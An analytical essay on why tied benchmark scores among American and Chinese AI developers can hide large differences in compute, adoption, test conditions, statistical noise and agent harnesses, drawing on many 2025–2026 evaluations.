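# Benchmark parity and real-world power among AI developers

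## What a claim of parity leaves out

A few companies build the general-purpose AI models that people use to write text and software, answer questions and operate computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are among the best known in China. Journalists, investors and officials rank these companies mostly by their models' scores on standard tests. When one company's best model scores about as well as another's, they tend to say the company has caught up. But the tests aren't designed to measure whether it has also caught up in its ability to bring things about in the world.

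A developer trains a model by running a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the strengths of the network's internal connections (its weights, or parameters) until the network makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished model is called inference. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text a little shorter than a word on average, and every token takes computation. A developer's inference compute, the computing capacity it can devote to inference, therefore limits how much work its model can do in a day. A developer with enough chips can run many thousands of copies (running instances) of a model at once, each on a different task.

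Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them. Other developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access, usually by the token, through an interface that other firms' software can call (an API). A frontier developer is, loosely, a company whose best model is at or near the best in existence. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines the term more strictly, as any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The leader at a given time is the developer with the best scores, and a follower is one trying to match it.

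A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Two developers have reached benchmark parity when their best models score the same on the same benchmarks, within the margin of error. Real-world power is a developer's ability to bring about outcomes outside tests. A developer can do this by running AI itself, by deciding who else may use it, and through the money, information and influence it gains in the process.

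Equal scores can hide large differences between models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing firm Vals AI gave seven American and Chinese models the same instructions for building an imaginary coffee shop's website. Most of the models achieved full functional accuracy, but the tokens cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Because most of the models completed the task perfectly, the test cannot rank them on harder work. It also doesn't measure how many such sites each company could build in a day or how many shop owners would hire it.

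### Five questions behind a score

A comparison of real-world power has to cover at least these:

1. What can one copy do? Benchmarks address this question, and they address it imperfectly. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release often overstate a system's practical usefulness, because the tests omit much of the complexity of real tasks.
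2. How many copies can the developer run, and for how long?
3. What are the copies connected to? A model with access to a company's accounts, a laboratory's instruments or an army's planning system can do things that the same model in a chat window cannot.
4. Who depends on them? Customers, firms and governments that would lose money, time or security by switching supplier give the developer influence over what they do.
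5. How fast can each of these grow?

The effects of capability, copies and connections roughly multiply, since a piece of work needs all three. Suppose that a follower's model is as capable as the leader's, but the follower can run only a tenth as many copies, and each copy is half as likely to have access to a system where it can do useful work. The follower then gets through about a twentieth of the leader's work (1 × 0.1 × 0.5), even though the two models' scores are identical. If any one of the three is near zero, strength in the others makes little difference. For example, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips and memory needed to turn it into useful computing power.

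The quantities multiply only partially. Customers who have built their operations around a developer's model remain somewhat dependent on that developer for a while, even if the model falls behind. Growth changes the other quantities over months and years. Extra copies do not always make up for a weaker model, and much of the disagreement below depends on this point.

### Why people care whether scores are equal

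One argument for optimism about AI relies on leading models having similar benchmark scores. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote that predictions of a single runaway system had failed. His post, reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), cites leading models "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and vigorous competition among five major American companies. It also quotes the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who inferred from the models' similar capabilities that we should expect a balance of power between many combinations of humans and AI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that competing models were spreading power. Sacks acknowledged that the race was dynamic and that this could change.

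The argument is that similar scores mean similar models, similar models mean similarly strong developers, and similarly strong developers can check one another. Srinivasan goes straight from the models to the balance of power. That step leaves out how many copies of each model are running, what they are connected to, and how much people depend on them. Developers with similar models could differ greatly in any of these.

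Eleven months later, the same kind of evidence alarmed Sacks. Kimi K3 had become the first Chinese model to top the Frontend Code Arena, a platform for evaluating AI, and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported his warning that the United States was in danger of losing the race to China. He could consistently welcome rivals at home and fear them abroad, but on both occasions he treated leaderboard rank as a measure of real-world power.

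### Compute, adoption or quality

Analysts who look past the leaderboard disagree about what matters most behind it. Lennart Heim, who led work on computing power at the research institute RAND, put the case for compute in April 2025. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, expected Chinese models to equal American ones within the year and thought that this would matter less than people feared. He compared chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still turn out one flagship product, though it cannot turn out many, or supply a large market, or try out new designs cheaply. In the same way a country short of chips can gather enough of them to train one excellent model, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. The shortage appears afterwards, in how many companies can stay at the frontier, how many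 experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. Heim asked readers to picture AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on the chips available. With roughly ten times China's compute, he wrote, the United States could put proportionally more of them to work. (The chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a reprint of the essay, gives 77 percent against 12, which is nearer six to one.)

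On broad measures, Chinese models did not match American ones on schedule. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged in April 2026 that the gap between them had not changed much. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close in July, and El Financiero says it practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model. Later in the year, the testing firm Artificial Analysis changed the method behind its index. Tom's Hardware then reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's newest model and 47 for Moonshot's, and an estimated lag of up to nine months, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

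Heim's argument holds despite the missed date, because it requires only that developers can have similar scores while their compute remains far apart. Epoch AI explains that a follower can approach a leader's scores by copying published methods and by distilling, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. On evidence it calls patchy, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. But distillation adds no chips to the follower's data centres, so the follower still struggles to run experiments and serve many users.

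The compute view has a weakness, because chips provide only capacity and no virtual workers run on idle ones. Tom's Hardware describes data centres in Asia with spare computing power after Washington tightened the rules on renting it to Chinese customers. Heim recognised this problem. He treated the American advantage as conditional on using it well, and suggested that the true measure of leadership might be how widely AI is deployed across an economy.

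People who put adoption first argue that a merely good model used in most factories, offices and ministries changes a country more than a superb one that few people use. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes China as betting on this approach, with cheap models of adequate quality, rapid spread through the domestic economy and into machines, and exports that bring data, influence over technical standards and leverage over the countries that buy them. According to the bank, the United States is betting that frontier capability will bring a lasting strategic advantage. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, draws much the same contrast. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for artificial general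 intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as able as a person at all kinds of tasks).

Some evidence suggests that cheap models spread. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have all adopted Chinese models, El Financiero reports, and the San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Polsia's founder added that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem, which suggests his loyalty to MiniMax is fairly weak. The models at Airbnb and the others run on local servers, where the Chinese developers have little ability to cut off access, so this kind of adoption helps the adopter more than it empowers the developer. Qian complains more broadly that commentators mistake the Chinese government's stated ambitions for achievements. A plan to put AI into every industry is evidence of intent, but it doesn't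 show the actual use on which the adoption view depends.

The case for quality rests on the claim that a stronger model does things that no number of weaker copies can do. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give it a precise form. Their subject is a common way of getting more from a weak model: let it attempt a problem again and again until an automatic check accepts an answer. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, repetition cannot remove them. Say that each attempt is correct with probability *p* and wrong but accepted with probability *f*, and that the check accepts every correct answer. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

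*p* / (*p* + *f*),

and the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With *p* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.1, two accepted answers in three are right, after ten attempts or ten million. A model that is right four times in five on its first attempt stays out of reach. Weaker models also tended to get more wrong answers past the check on the two sets of programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues examined, and once they counted the cost of wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

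This result supports the quality view within limits. Where a check is perfect, as with a formally verified mathematical proof, *f* is zero, and extra copies of a weak model help, but only if the model occasionally succeeds. The result also concerns repeated attempts at one problem. It doesn't cover many copies dividing a large job between them, and much ordinary work consists of many modest jobs.

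Anthropic makes the strategic version of the case in *2028* (2026), which names four fronts in the competition between the United States and China: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic change. It ranks intelligence as the most important. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together unaided. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this ranking, because it sells frontier models and wants tighter limits on its Chinese rivals' access to chips. But it grants that intelligence alone is not enough, and that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by putting them to use faster.

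So hardly anyone holds one of these views in its pure form, and people mostly disagree about which ingredient is scarcest. A genuine tie on benchmarks removes the most important difference between two developers if quality matters most, but leaves the important differences untouched if compute or adoption does.

### Laboratory, company, coalition or state

The discussion so far has assumed that it is clear what to compare, but often it is not. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, may be level with a competitor while Google as a whole is far ahead of it. As a laboratory, Google DeepMind is one of several organisations, including Anthropic, with a model near the frontier. But Google also designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres, and owns a search engine and a phone operating system through which it can offer a model to a very large number of people.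 Anthropic notes that Google is also increasing its chip production to meet demand from American frontier laboratories, so the company supplies some of Google DeepMind's rivals.

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power can change severalfold depending on whether one compares countries, companies or coalitions. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The gap between single companies was wider, with Google at about 15 percent of world compute and DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. The paper also estimated that if Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's share in one national project while American companies stayed separate, the project would have 10 percent of the world's compute and the leading American company 15 to 20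 percent, a ratio of at most two to one. Comparing coalitions would change the ratio again, since the best chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands.

Legislators face the same choice. California's law places extra duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. DLA Piper notes that a developer must include its affiliates' revenue in that total. A small laboratory that belongs to a rich group therefore counts as a large developer.

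A sensible rule is to compare bodies that can direct the resources being counted. Google's management can decide on its own to move chips from advertising to Gemini. The US government cannot move OpenAI's chips to Anthropic without legal powers or a deal, and a coalition of states needs its members' consent to redirect their resources. The rule also exposes a tension between two arguments that often appear together. Adding up American compute to show a national lead treats OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as parts of one force, while the hope that AI companies will check one another treats them as rivals. They may be rivals in peacetime and closer to one force in an emergency, but their chips cannot be counted as both pooled and rival at the same time.

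## Checking that the scores were earned on equal terms

A tie on a benchmark means something only if both models took the same test under the same conditions, and if the test could have revealed a difference between them. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Did both models face the same version of the same tasks?
2. Did they have the same inference budget, including the number of attempts?
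3. Were there enough tasks to tell two models apart?
4. Were both scores well short of the maximum?
5. Could either developer have tuned its model to the test?
6. Do the models also score alike in the domains that matter for the question at hand?

### The same tasks and the same model

A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, moved to a second version in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so scores from that spring and autumn may cover different problems. Evaluators also edit the tests they run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because a model given many attempts could get them right by guessing. They warn that their scores are not directly comparable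 with published ones.

Scores also depend on which version of a model is tested and how the test is set up. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also measured the capabilities of the leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Those results are suitable for judging what OpenAI or Anthropic could do with its own model, but they overstate what an ordinary customer can get from it. The harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task, can also change scores. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it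 suspects that differences in prompts, harness and token budget are the reason. Comparing one developer's score from CAISI with another's from a company blog therefore can't establish that their models are equally capable.

### Tokens and attempts

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much scores depend on the computation a model may use during a test. Their main experiment tested three generations of OpenAI's models and three of Anthropic's, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. The limit for each attempt was between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the model could resubmit any number of times until it began repeating itself.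 When an attempt grew too long for the model's memory, a summary replaced the earlier steps. The researchers added existing results from two cybersecurity tests with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens, which brought the total to 12 models.

Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Gains were about one point or less on the two software benchmarks, where published tests already allow large budgets, and on HealthBench, a medical test.

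The gap between models also changed with the token budget. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench (jobs done through a computer's command line) and the cyber tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones did. The rank correlation between a model's release date and that gain was 0.94 on the cyber tasks and 0.60 on the other two, where 1 would mean every newer model gained more than every older one. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the correlation was close to zero. So two models that tie at a small budget can score differently at a large one, but only on some kinds of work.

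AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, expresses the change as a time horizon. Here that means how long a cyber task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it 80% of the time. As tokens per task increased from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, while the horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. The difference grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio grew only from 3 to 3.5.

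These budget comparisons included only OpenAI and Anthropic models, none of them open-weight. Treating a leader's older model as a stand-in for a follower's newest one is an inference, and the direct evidence for it is mixed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matched open-weight models to closed ones on short cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The matches stayed the same when AISI repeated the comparison at 50 million tokens with a larger set of tasks.

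Equal tokens don't mean equal cost, either. At advertised prices, AISI put a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so the same money buys nearly twice as many tokens from Z.ai. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in earlier cyber tests, each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. GLM-5.2's lower price is therefore worth a little less than the gain from one doubling. Equal token budgets are fair for comparing models, but a customer's choice is closer to a comparison at equal spending. A developer running its own model is limited by the compute it can spare.

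Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score was 42 percent with one attempt and 61 percent with ten. If a developer reports a model's best of ten attempts, that model can therefore appear to match a better one that had a single attempt. Readers often cannot check for this because developers and evaluators leave out the test conditions. Of 61 published sources the researchers examined, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not give the number of submissions allowed.

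### How many tasks are enough

Every benchmark is a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen, so a score carries sampling error. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent problems, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With a true rate of 60 percent and 43 problems, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 43), or about 7.5 percentage points. Roughly 95 percent of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the true rate, or between 45 and 75 percent. A gap of a few points between two such scores is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

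The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If the errors are independent, its standard error is about 10.6 points, so an exact tie on 43 problems is compatible with a true gap of up to around 20 points in either direction. This makes parity easy to claim on a small test. For a five-point gap to equal two standard errors, each model would have to be tested on nearly 770 problems.

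The calculation is too pessimistic when both models are tested on the same problems, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. If two equally good models get different results on only a fifth of the 43 problems, the standard error of the gap falls to about 6.8 points. Evaluators should therefore publish results problem by problem. Repeating each problem several times also helps by averaging out random variation in a model's answers, but it cannot make up for a narrow choice of problems. McFadyen and colleagues had only 12 problems from FrontierMath, so readers should treat their result there as tentative.

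### Scores near the maximum

A large test can still hide a difference if it is too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple formula to put many models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* controls how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. If *α* is 1 and two models differ by one unit of capability, they score 50 and 73 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability. On a benchmark four units easier, they score about 98.2 and 99.3 percent, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to about one even though neither model has changed. A benchmark that is far too hard also narrows the gap, because both scores are close to zero.

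CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow this pattern. On three sets of problems from advanced high-school mathematics competitions, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5 and 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview between 95.0 and 99.5 percent, which is too close to rank them. But on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 percent of the available goals and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. Even specialist tests quickly become too easy. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost always complete the longest tasks in its suite of short cyber tasks, so the suite can no longer show how the two would do on longer ones.

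Small differences between scores near the maximum can matter a great deal in long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the job with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 97 percent per step, the probability is about 5 percent. The first model finishes nearly eight times as many jobs as the second, yet on a 43-problem test the two-point difference between them would be smaller than its own standard error.

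The independence assumption ignores a model's ability to notice and fix its mistakes. If the 97 percent model repaired nine in ten of its errors, it would finish about 74 percent of the jobs, twice as many as a 99 percent model that repaired none. Recovery does vary between models. AISI says that until late 2025 many models stopped benefiting from larger budgets because they struggled to keep track of their work and recover from failures. The assumption also ignores that errors may cluster. If all the 97 percent model's errors fell in 3 percent of its jobs, it would complete the other 97 percent. However, later steps in a long job may be harder than early ones, in which case a success rate measured on short tasks would overstate how well a model does on long ones. The example shows how much a small difference could matter, but measuring its actual effect requires a test with long tasks.

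### Tuning to the test

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can train on similar tasks without intending to cheat. Either can raise the model's score more than its general ability. Private tests offer some protection. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

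GLM-5.2's results on a public and a private test suggest, but don't prove, that it was tuned to public tests. It trailed GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified (75 against 81 percent) but by 36 on the private PortBench (42 against 78). Its gap to Opus 4.8 grew much less, from 12 points to 19, and most of that growth arose because scores near the maximum are squeezed together. Opus 4.8's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, while GPT-5.5's were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. GPT-5.5's larger lead on PortBench may simply reflect unusual skill at rewriting programs. The private result therefore undermines Z.ai's claim of near-parity, but it can't show whether Z.ai tuned its model to public tests more than Anthropic did.

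### The domains that matter

An overall score can also hide strengths and weaknesses that cancel out. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted and worse on one that uses images, while Google's tended the other way. They call this weak evidence of specialisation. Two such developers could tie on average and still have quite different abilities to act in the world.

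Anthropic took its example of a dangerous lead from cybersecurity. In *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber capability in October 2026. That is longer than the lag in general capability that Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found for Epoch AI in May. Other estimates from the same year don't all agree that cyber is where followers lag most:

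| Source and date | Domain | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, averaged since January |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

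The two CAISI rows are based on the release dates of the American models that CAISI judged most similar to GLM-5.2. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall, the reverse of Epoch AI's ordering.

AISI's range combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

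The July and October cyber figures do not establish that the gap narrowed and then widened again, because the ranges overlap and the tests differ. Epoch AI combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model constructs attacks from known weaknesses, while AISI's short tasks also cover areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The gap may still have widened, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce them.

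A follower's model can still do harm even if it lags by half a year. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model behind its October estimate, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

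## Comparing the software around the model

Without a harness, a language model can read and write text but cannot open a file or send an email. The choice of harness can also change a model's scores and costs. A comparison of what two developers can do therefore has to include their harnesses, although researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter.

### What a harness does during a task

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of runs by AI agents, meaning models working inside harnesses. In one task, an agent collects documents from a group of participants, one of whom has sent a revised résumé and a declaration that is still valid. The agent must file the current versions, keep a register of who has sent what, and remind only people whose documents are missing.

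The harness first assembles a prompt with general instructions, the task, and a description of each available tool. Clear instructions make the model more likely to start on the right files. Long instructions cost more because the harness usually resends them with every request, though providers charge much less for text they have recently processed.

When the model's reply calls a tool, the harness runs it, for example to list a message's attachments, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Tools help most when they match the ones the model tends to call. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from Alibaba, called nonexistent tools 69 times in 261 runs inside the harness Goose, and nearly all of those calls were for a tool that reads files. Goose provides a command line instead, which other models used to read text files without trouble.

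The model retains nothing between requests, so it can use only what the harness carries forward. That may include earlier messages, the model's reasoning and any notes it has written. In the document task, the fact that the declaration is still valid has to remain available until the agent fills in the register.

A long job eventually produces more text than the model can take in at once. The harness can then drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. Summarizing saves tokens on every later request but can discard evidence if done badly. In 38 of 237 runs that paired DeepSeek's V4 Flash with the harness Nanobot, a compaction notice replaced a tool's results before the model had read them. In one run with this pair, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and wrote no code of its own until its 46th request.

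Harnesses also help agents recover from mistakes by returning error messages, retrying failed commands or restoring a saved version. Agents recovered from about 90 percent of tool errors in one of Yao and colleagues' samples, and 403 of 1,400 perfect runs contained at least one error.

An agent should check its work before finishing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna received the same list of attachments in two harnesses. It kept both documents, a résumé and a declaration, in Goose, but in Hermes it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent a needless reminder. It then checked the files it had downloaded and found nothing wrong, because they agreed with the register and the reminder. A check against the original list would have caught the mistake. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that agents that tested their code after the last edit had roughly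 twice the odds of success on software tasks.

### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for several settings of reasoning effort, including these:

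| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The headline figures, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, OpenAI's context management added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. It also made most of the extra reasoning unnecessary. Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only about 2 in the Provider Adapter harness.

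OpenAI had explained the mechanism in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran that experiment itself and benefits from a test that suits its models, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra, on games outside the public set, are consistent with OpenAI's findings.

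A rival model that scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness would tie with Astra there, but the tie would not show whether the rival could also reach 99.9 percent with its own developer's context management. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between models and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

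### Ordinary work in seven harnesses

Yao and colleagues built 300 tasks covering a wider range of work, 274 of them general and 26 involving images or other media. They ran the general tasks with ten models in seven harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and five from other developers. Programs checked the finished files and gave partial credit for each completed part, but gave zero if the agent had done something forbidden. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

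Each combination of task, model and harness ran only once, so some of these gaps are due to luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found, in a much smaller experiment on 15 customer-service tasks, that changing the harness moved one model's average reward by as much as 0.267. But the noise in a single run was about 0.133. The size of a gap also depends on the worst harness in the set. Without Nanobot, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 6.6 points to 3.3.

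Even so, the results show how fragile a claim of parity can be. Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly tie in OpenCode, while Sol leads by almost 6 points in another independent harness, OpenClaw. The last column of this table divides the cost of an average attempt by the share of tasks that the agent completed in full, which gives the cost per solved task:

| Harness and model | Mean score | Fully completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
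|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 27.0% | $0.30 | $1.10 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 70.3 | 35.8% | $0.46 | $1.29 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 | 31.0% | $0.32 | $1.03 |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.3 | 67.4 | 26.6% | $0.21 | $0.77 |

GLM-5.3 completed more tasks than Sol in OpenCode and fewer in OpenClaw. Which model costs less also changes between the two. Z.ai charges much less per token than OpenAI, but GLM-5.3 used almost three times as many tokens as Sol in OpenCode.

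Cost per solved task excludes the labour of checking which attempts succeeded. If a person spent $5 checking each attempt, GLM-5.3 in OpenCode would become the cheapest of the four, at about $15 per solved task, while GLM-5.3 in OpenClaw would cost nearly $20. A higher completion rate would then save far more than lower spending on tokens. If a program can check the attempts for almost nothing, the setups with cheaper attempts cost less per solved task.

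Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, go further, arguing that the harness often matters more than the model when comparable frontier models work on long tasks. They ran three closely ranked models on 100 software tasks in three harnesses, twice each. The minimal harness had no compression, retries or checks, and the fullest had all three. Moving from the minimal to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved them by 2.5 to 5. They also report that six of nine comparisons between models reversed when the harness changed. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because one of the reversed leads was half a point, which is a single task in one of the two runs.

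### Studies in which the harness hardly mattered

Other careful experiments have found that the software around the model makes much less difference. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave agents 36 research tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model, with between 2 and 12 hours for each. They tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each developer's own harness. The three models ranked in the same order in every comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's best score in three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses.

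Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on 642 software tasks in three harnesses. Across harnesses, success rates varied by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3, and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model. The harness explained 0.3 percent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, about a ninth of the 2.7 percent explained by the model. Nearly all the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

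The same pattern appears in banking work, where agents score far below the maximum. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 100 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do. Each model's scores stayed within about two points across the harnesses, but GPT-5.2 took 1.8 times as long in the slowest harness as in the fastest. In a statistical analysis across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

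### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models with similar scores and included a deliberately bare harness, which makes the model look unimportant and the harness important. Dan and colleagues compared three working harnesses and included a clearly weaker model, which has the opposite effect. Neither ratio holds for AI agents in general. The similar models are relevant to parity, but the bare harness isn't, because a serious developer would not deploy one.

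How much the harness matters also depends on the task. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to learn the rules as it plays, and almost everything it learns is in text that the harness may discard. In software work, most of the progress is saved in the code, so an agent that forgets where it was can reread the files and rerun the tests. This probably explains why memory raised scores by 36 points in the puzzles, while Kimi K3 could solve 97.5 percent of Dan and colleagues' tasks with a bare command-line harness.

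Stronger models are usually less affected by an awkward harness. Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much that score varied across harnesses. This is only a tendency, since Astra, a very strong model, still lost more than a third of its score when the harness discarded its reasoning.

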